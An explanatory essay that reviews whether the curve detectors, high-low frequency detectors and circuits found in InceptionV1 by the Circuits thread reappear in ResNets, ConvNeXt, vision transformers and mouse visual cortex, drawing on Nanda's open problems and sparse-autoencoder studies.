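# Do curve detectors and other InceptionV1 findings hold in other image models?

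## What the Circuits thread found and what Nanda asked others to test

InceptionV1, or GoogLeNet, is a neural network from 2014 that classifies photographs. Google researchers trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, to assign each picture to one of a thousand categories. Between 2020 and 2021, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others, most of them at OpenAI, published the Circuits thread, a series of articles about this one network, in the online journal Distill. They studied its individual neurons, asking what each one responds to and how its connections produce that response. The neurons they studied most closely include some that detect curves and some that detect a change from fine to coarse texture.

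InceptionV1 was already old by then, and image models have changed a good deal since. If the findings hold only for that network, they tell us little about image models in general. Neel Nanda works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to turn the numbers inside a trained network back into an algorithm that a person can follow. In *200 COP in MI*, his list of open problems from 2022–23, he asked other researchers to test how far the Circuits findings and methods carry over to ResNets, vision transformers and ConvNeXt.

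### Neurons, weights and ways of looking at them

InceptionV1 is a stack of layers with about 10,000 neurons in all. The first five layers, where most of this story takes place, hold 1,056 of them and have the names conv2d0, conv2d1, conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b. A neuron here means a channel: one detector that the network applies at every position in the image. The output of neuron $j$ at position $p$ is

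$$a_j(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_j + \sum_i \sum_d W_{ij}(d)\, a_i(p+d)\Big)$$

where the $a_i$ are the outputs of neurons in the layer before, $d$ runs over a small window of neighbouring positions, and $b_j$ is a constant. This is a convolution followed by a "ReLU", the step that replaces negative totals with zero. The thing to notice is that the connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, 5×5 for instance, and not a single number. A positive weight in the top left of the grid means that the later neuron fires more when the earlier one fires up and to the left of it. A negative weight means that it fires less. Training sets all these numbers; no engineer chooses them.

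To interpret a grid of weights, a researcher needs to know what the neurons at both ends respond to. Feature visualization helps by producing an image that activates a neuron very strongly. Because the neuron turns an image into a number and pixels can vary continuously, a researcher can start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise that number. A tuning curve, which the Circuits team adopted from visual neuroscience, plots the neuron's response as one property of the stimulus, such as its orientation, varies.

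Some neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The Circuits team attributed this to superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading some of them over several neurons that also have other roles. A feature is a property of the image that the network represents with one neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) reports that by mid-2020 the team understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

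The architectures on Nanda's list depart from this pattern. A ResNet is also a convolutional network, but its blocks add their outputs to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later blocks take as input. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes information between them by attention, computing for each image how much each patch should draw on the others. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network that combines ideas from ResNets and vision transformers.

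### Ten neurons that detect curves

Layer mixed3b contains ten curve detectors. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels in one orientation, and responds less and less as the curve turns away from that orientation. In *Zoom In*, the thread's opening essay, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) picked them as a test case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepted, and detectors for ears or faces, which many researchers doubted. The essay does not count neurons for circles, spirals or other shapes that merely contain a curve as curve detectors.

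The team did its most laborious work on one of the ten, 3b:379 (neuron 379 of mixed3b). Feature visualization produced curves every time, even when the team added a term that rewards variety among the images. This is causal evidence, since the procedure puts things into an image only because they raise the neuron's response. But feature visualization shows only what the neuron responds to most strongly, so it would miss a weaker response to something unrelated.

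The team then looked at how neuron 3b:379 responds to ordinary photographs. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, and it fires in only 11% of cases. It responds most strongly to clean curves in its preferred orientation, and weakly to curves that are too flat or slightly off angle. Values near zero come mostly from images with straight lines or no curves, and the most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

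Many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, but the neuron responds to the curve of the clock's rim rather than to the clock as a whole. This can be checked by visualizing which neurons in the layer below made it fire on a given photograph. The input to its ReLU is a weighted sum of those neurons' outputs, so multiplying each output by its weight gives that neuron's exact contribution.

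Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The sample drew equally from every level of activation, and his labels separated cleanly along that scale. But strong activations are so rare that, across ImageNet as a whole, most of the images that count as curves under his labels activate the neuron weakly or not at all. The team therefore weighted each level of activation by its size as well as its frequency, reasoning that a strong signal affects later layers more than a faint one. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the neuron's output.

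A sceptic would question the remaining 45%, which the team attributed to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The first explanation has some support, because the weight-by-weight analysis revealed faint curves in many photographs where Cammarata had seen none.

Drawn stimuli avoid the labelling problem, since whoever draws a curve knows its angle and radius. Simple drawings excited the neurons by up to 24 standard deviations above their average over the dataset. Colour and brightness made little difference. As a control, the team also drew corners. A corner excites a curve detector somewhat, mainly when one of its arms lies along the tangent of the curve it detects, and the response grew steadily as the team rounded the corner into an arc. One weakness was that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the response by several standard deviations.

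The team also tested the ten neurons as a group. When they rotated photographs that excite one neuron, its response fell in a bell shape while its neighbour's rose. Together, the ten neurons cover the circle of orientations, except for two large gaps near the top and smaller ones at the bottom. Some neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported curve detectors that the study of single neurons had missed.

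This evidence makes it hard to argue that 3b:379 detects something else that just happens to occur with curves. Olah and colleagues concede that the neuron could also respond to a rare second stimulus.

### How the network builds a curve detector

The first layer consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at one angle and position. The next layer combines these into edge detectors that tolerate small shifts. Layer conv2d2 combines short edges into the first detectors for lines and very small curves. Layer mixed3a has line detectors and proper but rough curve detectors, many of which also respond faintly to a curve facing the opposite way. The ten curve detectors in mixed3b are built mainly from these line and early curve detectors, and they no longer respond to opposite-facing curves.

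The last step is the easiest to read from the weights. In the 5×5 grid of weights from an early curve detector to a late one with the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects, and the weights around them are near zero or slightly negative. The later neuron is therefore excited when the earlier one detects pieces of curve with the right orientation along that arc. If the early detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve with the wrong orientation suppresses the later neuron's response. If the two detectors are slightly out of line with each other, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the two agree better.

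These grids are simplified. Many mixed3b neurons receive the previous layer's output through an intermediate step that reduces it to fewer channels. The team multiplied the weights into and out of that step together, which ignores the ReLU between them. There is also a long tail of small connections that nobody has explained.

What makes the whole thing manageable is that the ten detectors are nearly copies of one another. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe such a family with the mathematical notion of equivariance. If $f(x)$ is the list of the ten neurons' responses at a point in image $x$, and $g$ is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn, then approximately

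$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

where $g$ on the right-hand side shifts each response along to the next neuron in the family. Turning the image comes to the same thing as relabelling the neurons. The weights follow suit: from one detector to the next, the arc of positive weights rotates, and so does the identity of the early detectors that excite and inhibit. The article demonstrates this on four detectors at right angles to one another, which the team says it selected because their weights are clean. Real families can have holes where a rotated copy is missing.

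In a 2021 call for research proposals, Olah estimated that equivariance simplifies early-layer circuits by as much as 50 times. In a small experiment, the team also trained a model loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. The model developed its own analogues of the curve detectors and several other families. Its accuracy was abysmal by the team's own account, since they had made no effort to tune it.

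### Writing the circuit by hand

If the account of the circuit is right, weights written from scratch should produce curve detectors, and the team showed that they do. Olah describes the result as a clean-room reimplementation. A small Python program filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, from the first edge detectors up to the curve detectors. Nanda puts the circuit at about 50,000 parameters, and in 2021 it was the largest that anyone had reverse-engineered.

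*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared handwritten neurons with the learned ones on drawn curves and found that their responses approximately matched over a range of radii and orientations. Nanda goes further, saying that putting the handwritten neurons into the network "(mostly)" recovered its original performance. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have faced a test in which failure would be so clear. However, the handwritten detectors are less robust to colour and texture than the originals, which matters because ignoring colour and texture is part of what makes a curve detector useful on photographs.

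High-low frequency detectors respond to fine, busy texture on one side of their field of view and smooth or coarse texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes this pattern as a directional transition in spatial frequency. A typical example is the edge of a sharply focused animal against a blurred background.

### What would count as the same feature in another model

*Zoom In* made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of features people can understand, that weights connect these features into circuits people can also understand, and that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The last claim is the universality hypothesis, and nothing above provides evidence for or against it.

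Earlier researchers had found that separately trained networks develop neurons whose responses correlate strongly. Olah and colleagues considered this suggestive but not conclusive, because neurons that detect different features can also correlate. For example, if one network has a detector for fur texture and another has a detector for dog bodies, their responses will correlate over a set of photographs full of dogs, but only the fur detector would respond to a fur rug.

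They therefore set a stricter standard, which is to characterise several features carefully and then show that those same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models. Establishing that circuits are universal too would require finding the analogous features in several consecutive layers of several models and showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. For curves, this means repeating something like the work on 3b:379 in a second network, using rotated photographs and drawn arcs, with corners as a control. It also means checking whether the weights are positive along the arc and whether early curve detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit later ones.

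The team did not claim to have met this standard. They wrote that every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully had curve detectors, and they showed examples of both families from a handful of other convolutional networks. But they called this evidence "anecdotal" and said they had not yet put enough work into comparing models to give confident answers. They suspected that the hypothesis was true, but left open whether a few low-level features were the rule or the exception.

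The team planned three articles on the curve family, covering the neurons' behaviour, the circuit, and how the curves compare between models. The first came out in 2020 and the second in January 2021. The thread's list of articles doesn't include the third, which was meant to give a fuller comparison between models and so address the question Nanda later raised.

Olah and colleagues said that the kind of research that makes sense depends on how far universality holds. If it holds in a strong form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stop changing every year. In intermediate cases, only some lessons would transfer between models.

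### Nanda's problems

Nanda specialises in language models, and his post opens with a warning that it may contain errors for that reason. He credits work on image models with helping to convince him that reverse-engineering a network was possible at all. But all else being equal, he would rather new researchers worked on language models. He wants to understand and help align a system with human-level abilities, and he thinks language models are far more likely to be at the core of such a system.

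But Nanda also values a varied research portfolio, distrusts anyone's guesses (including his own) about which architecture will matter, and believes people do their best research on whatever fascinates them. He is most interested in what image models can reveal about reverse engineering in general, including how much effort is wasted if the field moves to a new architecture and whether understanding one model makes the next much easier to understand. These are questions about universality from the perspective of someone choosing what to work on.

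Each problem has a difficulty grade, from A for beginners' problems up to D. A shared list, the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, has one column for completed work and another for people who have started, and relies on researchers to report their own progress. Several of the problems build directly on the curve detectors:

- 7.4 (grade B–C): how well can one write curve detectors by hand, for example with colour included, and how much of the original performance comes back?
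- 7.5 (C): can one write any other circuit by hand? Nanda would begin with other neurons in the early layers.
- 7.6 (D): does the published account of the curve circuit survive causal scrubbing? This is a test from the research group Redwood, which replaces activations inside a network in ways that should make no difference if the account is right. Nanda expects that adapting it to images will take real conceptual work, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to make for images.
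- 7.7 (B): do families like the rotated curves exist in late layers, where the symmetry would probably be more conceptual? Left-facing and right-facing dog detectors are his example.
- 7.14 (C): if one trains InceptionV1 again and saves copies along the way, do the curve detectors appear suddenly?

The problems about other architectures are broader. Problem 7.1 (B–C) is to find out how much of a ResNet one can reverse-engineer with the Circuits techniques, and Nanda recommends running feature visualization on an openly available one. Problem 7.2 (B–C) is to find out whether the methods for image circuits can be combined with those for transformers, and which of them break. He would start by plotting which patches the attention heads in the first layers draw on, running feature visualization on the neurons, and measuring how much each neuron in the final layer adds directly to each category's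 score. Problem 7.3 (C) is the same question for ConvNeXt, and Nanda doesn't suggest where to begin. A later version of the list, *Image Model Interpretability*, grades all three C.

Testing these findings in other models is difficult partly because the standard of proof in *Zoom In* relies on a network built like InceptionV1. The essay defines a circuit by the weights between features in adjacent layers. In a transformer, every layer reads from the residual stream and adds to it, which creates implicit weights between neurons many layers apart, as Olah explains in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He adds that even ResNets do not work in quite the same way, that attention heads are a new kind of unit that convolutional networks lack, and that superposition is much more common in transformers than in vision models. A researcher could find a curve detector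 in a vision transformer and still have no 5×5 grid of weights to compare with the one in mixed3b. Of the three designs, a ResNet preserves the most of the original method, since its neurons still connect through small grids of weights.

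## Evidence from inspecting neurons and weights in other convolutional networks

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues showed examples of both families from four convolutional networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNetV2-50 has a residual stream, so the designs differ a good deal. The team also reported both families in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks it had trained from scratch on ImageNet, and in models trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise kinds of places.

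Pictures like these can establish that a feature exists. If feature visualization produces a curve for some neuron in VGG19, then curves excite that neuron. But a layer can have hundreds of neurons, and someone looking for a curve detector will naturally show the one that looks most like a curve. The picture doesn't show whether the neuron also fires at corners, or whether other neurons detect curves at other orientations. The team said it found curve detectors in every model it examined carefully, which suggests that it wasn't hiding failures, but it didn't say how many models that was.

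The thread went further with high-low frequency detectors than with curve detectors. High-low frequency detectors are the best-documented case of an InceptionV1 finding that holds in other convolutional networks.

### How InceptionV1 builds a high-low frequency detector

The team found fifteen of these detectors in layer mixed3a, one layer before the ten curve detectors. The team had not expected them. Biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals, and it is easy to guess how a network might build one from edges, but nobody had looked for neurons that compare textures.

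A change of texture is enough to activate these neurons, even without a blurred background or the edge of an object. One of them fires at the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, and at the text of a watermark. To test this more carefully, the team drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle of the pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

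A network could build such a detector in at least two ways. It could start from neurons that already detect small texture changes in a particular direction, or it could take neurons that detect fine or coarse texture regardless of direction and combine fine on one side with coarse on the other. The weights from the layer below, conv2d2, show that InceptionV1 mostly does the second. For a detector that responds to fine texture on the left, the strongest inputs fall into two groups, neurons that excite it from the left and inhibit it from the right, and neurons that do the reverse. Every detector in the family has the same two groups of inputs, in a different spatial arrangement.

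To check that the groups were real, the team used non-negative matrix factorization, a way of approximating a large table of numbers by a few simple components. Let $W_{ij}(d)$ be the weight from neuron $i$ in the earlier layer to detector $j$, at offset $d$. With two components, the approximation is

$$W_{ij}(d) \approx h_i\,u_j(d) + l_i\,v_j(d), \qquad h_i \ge 0,\quad l_i \ge 0$$

The numbers $h_i$ and $l_i$ measure how strongly neuron $i$ belongs to each group. They make up the "channel factor", which cannot be negative. The grids $u_j$ and $v_j$ make up the "spatial factor", which shows where each group excites or inhibits detector $j$, so its values can be positive or negative.

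A factorization like this returns two components whatever the weights are, so what matters is what the components respond to. Feature visualization produced a generic fine texture for one and a generic coarse texture for the other. The team then tested both components on images with a single texture throughout. One responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and both responses depended little on the texture's orientation.

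The two grids for each detector are also close to opposites: where the high-frequency component excites, the low-frequency one inhibits. If we treat them as exact opposites, so that $v_j = -u_j$, the detector's total input simplifies to

$$b_j + \sum_d u_j(d)\,\big[H(p+d) - L(p+d)\big]$$

where $H = \sum_i h_i a_i$ and $L = \sum_i l_i a_i$ are the activities of the two components. At each nearby position the detector takes the excess of fine texture over coarse. It adds this up on one side and subtracts it on the other.

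The account leaves some details unexplained. For example, neuron 181 in conv2d2 already detects texture contrast with a spatial layout of its own, yet its weights suggest that the network mostly uses it as another source of high-frequency signal rather than for that layout.

### The same two components in other networks

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* also covers several other networks. The matches to InceptionV1's detectors are individual neurons, not combinations of neurons fitted to resemble them, and they occur at similar depths, measured as the layer's index divided by the total number of layers.

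| Network | Depth of the detectors | Both components recovered from the weights |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | about 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | about 29% | yes |
| InceptionV4 | about 33% | not reported |
| InceptionV3 | not reported | yes |
| ResNetV2-50 | about 29% | yes |

The team reports that each network has its own family of curve detectors covering the full circle of orientations, though the exact orientations vary. It also found candidate curve detectors for three orientations in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places.

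The last column is evidence that these networks share a circuit as well as a feature. In AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, factorizing the weights again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency component with nearly opposite spatial weights. The networks could have built the same feature from smaller texture-contrast detectors, but they all use the same components in the same arrangement.

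InceptionV1's architecture may have made the split look cleaner than it is, but it can't explain similar results in other models. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, as in the curve circuit, the signal passes through a bottleneck with fewer channels. The multiplied-out weights therefore had to be a sum of a few products, each a list of channels times a grid, which is almost the form that the factorization is meant to find. The team raised this possibility itself and answered that similar components appear in models with no such bottleneck at that point.

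This evidence meets much of the standard set in *Zoom In*, but not all of it. The comparison covers a single step of the circuit rather than several consecutive layers. The published tuning curves all come from InceptionV1, as does the analysis of how later layers use the detectors. In that analysis, eight of the twenty mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to the detectors help to detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer texture. In ResNetV2-50, the factorization covers two neighbouring convolutions inside one block, so it didn't have to deal with the residual stream.

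### A similar feature in mouse visual cortex

Olah and colleagues also argued that if biologists found a feature in a brain that was first discovered in an artificial network, this would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Curve detectors wouldn't qualify because biologists already knew about them. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

Researchers have since found something close to them in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons in the first visual area of the cortex while mice looked at 5,100 photographs. They trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, then used it to synthesise twenty images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible while still exciting the neuron strongly. When they showed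 these images to the same mice, the neurons responded on average at 75% of the level that their single best image produced. The network had predicted 85%.

Many neurons had a receptive field (the part of the image a neuron responds to) with two parts. One part responded to almost any crop of a preferred texture, while the other required a fixed pattern. In 76.5% of the neurons, the texture part preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed-pattern part. The researchers also filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and angles, and ran these images through the predictive model. For 99.1% of the model's neurons, the image that produced the strongest response contained a boundary. For 39.2%, the two sides of that boundary differed only in frequency.

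Ding and colleagues write that this "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is real, but the low-frequency half of a mouse neuron responds to a particular pattern, whereas the low-frequency component in InceptionV1 responds to coarse texture in general. The preference for a finer texture on one side is also common among the mouse neurons, while in InceptionV1 it defines a family of fifteen. The experiments with stripes took place in the model, not in the animals.

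The researchers searched for whatever variations a neuron tolerates and made the comparison afterwards, so the study wasn't designed to test the prediction either. That helps in one way, because they weren't looking for a match. I think it is good evidence that brains and image classifiers both use changes in spatial frequency to find boundaries, and weaker evidence that they use the same feature to do so.

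### Scale invariance in ResNet18

The evidence above does not cover the running sum between blocks, which is what is new about a ResNet. Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, used feature visualization to study how this sum helps the smallest member of the ResNet family recognise the same thing at different sizes.

The blocks of ResNet18 add their outputs to their inputs channel by channel. Longon hypothesized that a channel might carry a small version of a feature in a block's input and a larger version of the same feature in the block's output. After the addition, the channel would respond to both sizes.

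He set two criteria for such a channel. Write $\mathrm{In}_c$, $\mathrm{Pre}_c$ and $\mathrm{Post}_c$ for channel $c$ at the block's input, just before the addition and just after it. Let $\hat X_{\mathrm{In}}$ and $\hat X_{\mathrm{Pre}}$ be the feature visualizations for the channel at the first two points, and let $S$ enlarge the central part of an image to twice its size. Then the channel passes if

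$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{Pre}_c(\hat X_{\mathrm{In}})\big) < \mathrm{Pre}_c\big(S(\hat X_{\mathrm{In}})\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{3} < \frac{\mathrm{Post}_c(\hat X_{\mathrm{In}})}{\mathrm{Post}_c(\hat X_{\mathrm{Pre}})} < \frac{3}{2}$$

The block's own output must respond more strongly to the input channel's preferred image when that image is enlarged, and the final channel must respond about equally to the preferred images of the input channel and the block's output.

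In block 2.1, 23 channels passed, and in block 3.1, 46 did, about 18% of the channels in each block. Six passed in one earlier block and two in another, and none passed in the other blocks that Longon probed. The features in block 3.1 include cylinders at various angles, a spotted texture and a complex curve.

To test whether these channels matter for recognition, Longon fixed them at their average values and measured the network's accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by various amounts. He compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from fixing the same number of randomly chosen channels. The scale-invariant channels might simply be more useful in general, so for block 2.1 he used only random sets that, when fixed, lowered accuracy on normal-size photographs more than the scale-invariant channels did. Such sets were rare in block 3.1, so there he allowed sets that lowered it slightly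 less.

Losing the scale-invariant channels reduced accuracy relatively more on enlarged photographs than on normal-size ones. The effect was small but held at every enlargement, from 10% to 50%. Longon calls the findings tentative. His criteria rely entirely on synthetic images. He also hasn't checked whether the weights that build the two sizes of a feature are scaled copies of each other, as he notes they should be if a block contains both sizes. Other mechanisms may also contribute to recognition across sizes, and looking at single channels would miss features that superposition has spread over several.

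The study shows that the thread's methods can produce results in a ResNet. It doesn't re-test the curve detectors, and the mechanism it proposes could not exist in InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. But Olah and colleagues had traced a similar pattern in InceptionV1, where separate pathways detect dog heads facing left and right, and later neurons combine them into a detector for both. The ResNet mechanism also combines two versions of a feature, one small and one large, so the general pattern may carry over even where the specific mechanism can't.

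### What the filters of ConvNeXt can and cannot tell us

No published study appears to have looked for curve detectors in ConvNeXt. The closest work is about the shapes of its filters, which are small grids of weights.

InceptionV1 has a separate grid for every pair of earlier and later neurons. ConvNeXt instead uses a "depthwise" convolution, which applies just one grid to each channel, and a second step then mixes the channels at each position separately. If we leave out the normalisation between the two steps, the weight from channel $i$ to a later neuron $j$ is

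$$W_{ij}(d) = m_{ij}\,K_i(d)$$

where $K_i$ is the channel's only grid and $m_{ij}$ is a single number. According to *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters from the "master key filters hypothesis"* (2025), the depthwise convolution is the only step in a ConvNeXt block that performs spatial filtering.

In InceptionV1, one early curve detector connects to different late ones through differently shaped grids of weights. In a ConvNeXt block, every later neuron receives channel $i$ through the same grid, and can only strengthen that input, weaken it or flip its sign. A rotated family of curve detectors would need more channels or more blocks, so even a perfect set in ConvNeXt would have a somewhat different circuit from InceptionV1's.

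In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) collected more than a million 7×7 filters from ConvNeXt and related networks, and trained a small network to compress each filter into a single number and reconstruct it from that number. The filters fell into about ten patterns. Some have a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, some are positive on one side and negative on the other, and some look like crosses. The method could classify 95% of the filters in a small ConvNeXt and 97% in its successor, ConvNeXtV2, but only 57% in another depthwise network, ConvMixer.

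By contrast, Babaiee and colleagues saw no structure in random samples of filters from ordinary convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet. This need not contradict the Circuits thread, because the arcs in the curve circuit become visible only once one knows what the neurons at both ends detect. A random sample of filters from InceptionV1 would probably look like noise too.

In a follow-up, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of filters that could replace all the others. They started with fifty candidates and repeatedly dropped the one whose removal least reduced the performance of a small ConvNeXtV2. After a second, finer round, eight were left. They then replaced every filter in the trained networks with the closest of the eight, allowing only a change of scale and a constant offset. Without retraining,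 the ImageNet accuracy of the largest ConvNeXtV2, which has nearly 50,000 filters, fell from 86.3% to 82.8%. With eight random filters, it fell to about 0.1%.

The search used accuracy in ConvNeXtV2 as its guide, so the results in HorNet, a depthwise network of quite different design, are stronger evidence. With the same eight filters, the accuracy of the smallest HorNet model fell from 82.3% to 76.0%. When the researchers instead trained that model from scratch with the eight filters frozen, learning only the offsets and the rest of the network, it reached 81.8%.

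This is good evidence for a kind of universality, and it comes from an intervention as well as from similarities between filters. But these filters are much simpler than a curve detector. A filter that is positive on one side and negative on the other could help detect an edge or, applied to a channel that carries fine texture, supply half of a high-low frequency detector. We can't tell which from its shape alone. If networks can learn almost equally well with eight frozen filters, most of what distinguishes one feature from another must come from how the network mixes its channels. To find out whether ConvNeXt has curve detectors, someone would have to study those mixing weights and the neurons they connect, much as the Circuits team did in InceptionV1.

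## Evidence from sparse autoencoders in InceptionV1 and vision transformers

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from comparing single neurons. This works only if each network has a dedicated neuron for the feature, which may not be true under superposition. Suppose one network has a neuron for curves that bulge upwards, while another represents the same curves as a particular combination of three neurons, each of which also responds to fur or printed text. Someone checking the second network neuron by neuron will conclude that it has no detector for these curves.

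A layer can contain some clean neurons and still not be safe to interpret one neuron at a time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks, showed that neurons with one meaning and neurons with several can coexist in the same network, and that many neurons have one main feature plus fainter secondary ones. So InceptionV1 could have ten clean curve neurons and still represent other curves in a form that examining individual neurons would miss. The problem is worse in transformers. No ReLU acts on the separate entries of the residual stream, so nothing in the design encourages features to line up with those entries.

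### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, to find the combinations of neurons that act as features. Let $x$ be the list of $d$ numbers that a layer holds at one position in the image. In the "TopK" version, the SAE computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

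The vector $z$ has one entry for each of the dictionary's $f$ features, and $f$ is usually several times larger than $d$. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ is an $f \times d$ matrix that scores how strongly each feature is present. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a $d \times f$ matrix whose columns are the features' directions, and it rebuilds $x$ from the remaining features. The constant $b_{\text{pre}}$ is a learned vector with $d$ entries. Training mainly reduces the squared error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. Because only $k$ features are available at a time, the error is lowest if each direction captures something that often occurs by itself.

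An SAE will produce a dictionary of directions from any activations, and the researcher chooses its size and sparsity. A direction that looks like a curve detector therefore needs the same tests as a neuron that looks like one.

### More curve detectors in InceptionV1

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained SAEs on the model's five early layers, using a penalty instead of TopK to keep feature activations sparse. She then measured how the features responded to drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the Circuits team had done with neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations that no neuron covered.

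She also found neurons that split into simpler parts. Neuron 359 in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. It contributed mainly to three SAE features, one for each curve and one for both. Gorton suspected that the feature for both was a failure of the SAE, so she trained two more SAEs with stronger penalties. The double-curve feature grew weaker each time and the single-curve features grew stronger, which fits her suspicion. Another neuron, which detects boundaries with a preference for fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

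Gorton calls this a very early report and supports it with examples, not a systematic survey. She also trained the mixed3b SAE on only one of the layer's parallel branches, where the curve detectors are concentrated. When she later trained one on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely within that branch, so the single-branch SAE must have missed some. Still, the main result shows that the layer represents at least some of the curves that its individual neurons don't detect, so other models should be compared with the fuller curve family that includes the SAE features.

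She used Lucent, a PyTorch library for feature visualization that includes a copy of InceptionV1. In a footnote, she reports that the copy differed from the original TensorFlow model in a normalisation step, which significantly changed the network's behaviour. She submitted a correction, but a researcher attempting that comparison with the uncorrected copy could mistake a software difference for a failed replication.

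Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, then automated the search for families. She took each image in 16 rotations, with and without a mirror flip, and trained a dictionary to predict mixed3b's activations for all 32 versions from the original alone. Each feature therefore has a record of how it changes as the image is rotated or flipped. Two features belong to the same family if rotating or flipping one record makes it resemble the other. The features formed clusters that largely matched the families the Circuits team had proposed, and did so more clearly than an ordinary SAE's features. The curve features repeated only after a full turn and a line feature after half a turn, as expected. The method doesn't require hand-picked neurons, so it would suit a comparison between models, but Gorton applied it only to InceptionV1.

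More recent work suggests that even the fuller count of curve detectors says little about the network. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, whose co-authors include Nick Cammarata, replaced single directions with blocks of directions that switch on together. One block stayed active for curves of every orientation. Its contribution $m(\theta)$ for a curve at angle $\theta$ traces a closed loop, which the team broke down into waves:

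$$m(\theta) \approx \sum_{\omega} \big[a_\omega \cos(\omega\theta) + b_\omega \sin(\omega\theta)\big]$$

The coefficients $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are vectors, and $\omega$ is the number of times the wave repeats in a full turn. Enough waves can describe any loop, but a few describe most of this one. Although the team gave the block 16 dimensions, the first three waves account for 59%, 18% and 12% of its variance. The wave with $\omega = 2$ has the same value for a curve and its upside-down copy, which may explain why some curve neurons respond to both.

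On this account, each curve neuron or SAE feature projects the same loop onto a different direction and so responds to one range of angles. A larger or sparser SAE could cut the loop into more pieces even if the network stayed the same, so a better question for another model would be whether it has the same loop. Fel and colleagues also studied a vision transformer, DINOv3, but mostly its final layer, where one would not expect simple curve detectors.

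### Curve features in three vision transformers

Nanda's problem 7.2 is to find out whether methods for studying image circuits can be combined with those for transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is the most direct attempt so far. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of three vision transformers: one trained on ImageNet labels; CLIP, trained to match images with captions; and DINOv2, trained on images without labels.

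The researchers decided against feature visualization because earlier studies had found that it gives less interpretable results in vision transformers, a finding that partly answers Nanda's question about which methods break. Instead, they looked at the images and patches that activate each feature most strongly. In a blind comparison, they and 16 non-experts rated the interpretability of SAE features and raw neurons. Both groups found the SAE features more interpretable in every layer. The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. Colours and lines are common in early layers, and objects and their parts are common in later ones.

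The vision transformer's early features are sensitive to patch boundaries. One feature in the first layer detects L-shaped corners, but only if the corner fits within a single patch rather than straddling two. InceptionV1's early features have no comparable blind spots because a convolution slides its detectors across the image in small steps.

To test for curve detectors, the researchers drew images with a curve in every patch and varied the curve's angle and curvature. Each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised model responded to its own range of angles, and together the features covered the full circle. This is good evidence that a vision transformer has a family of features tuned to the orientation of curves.

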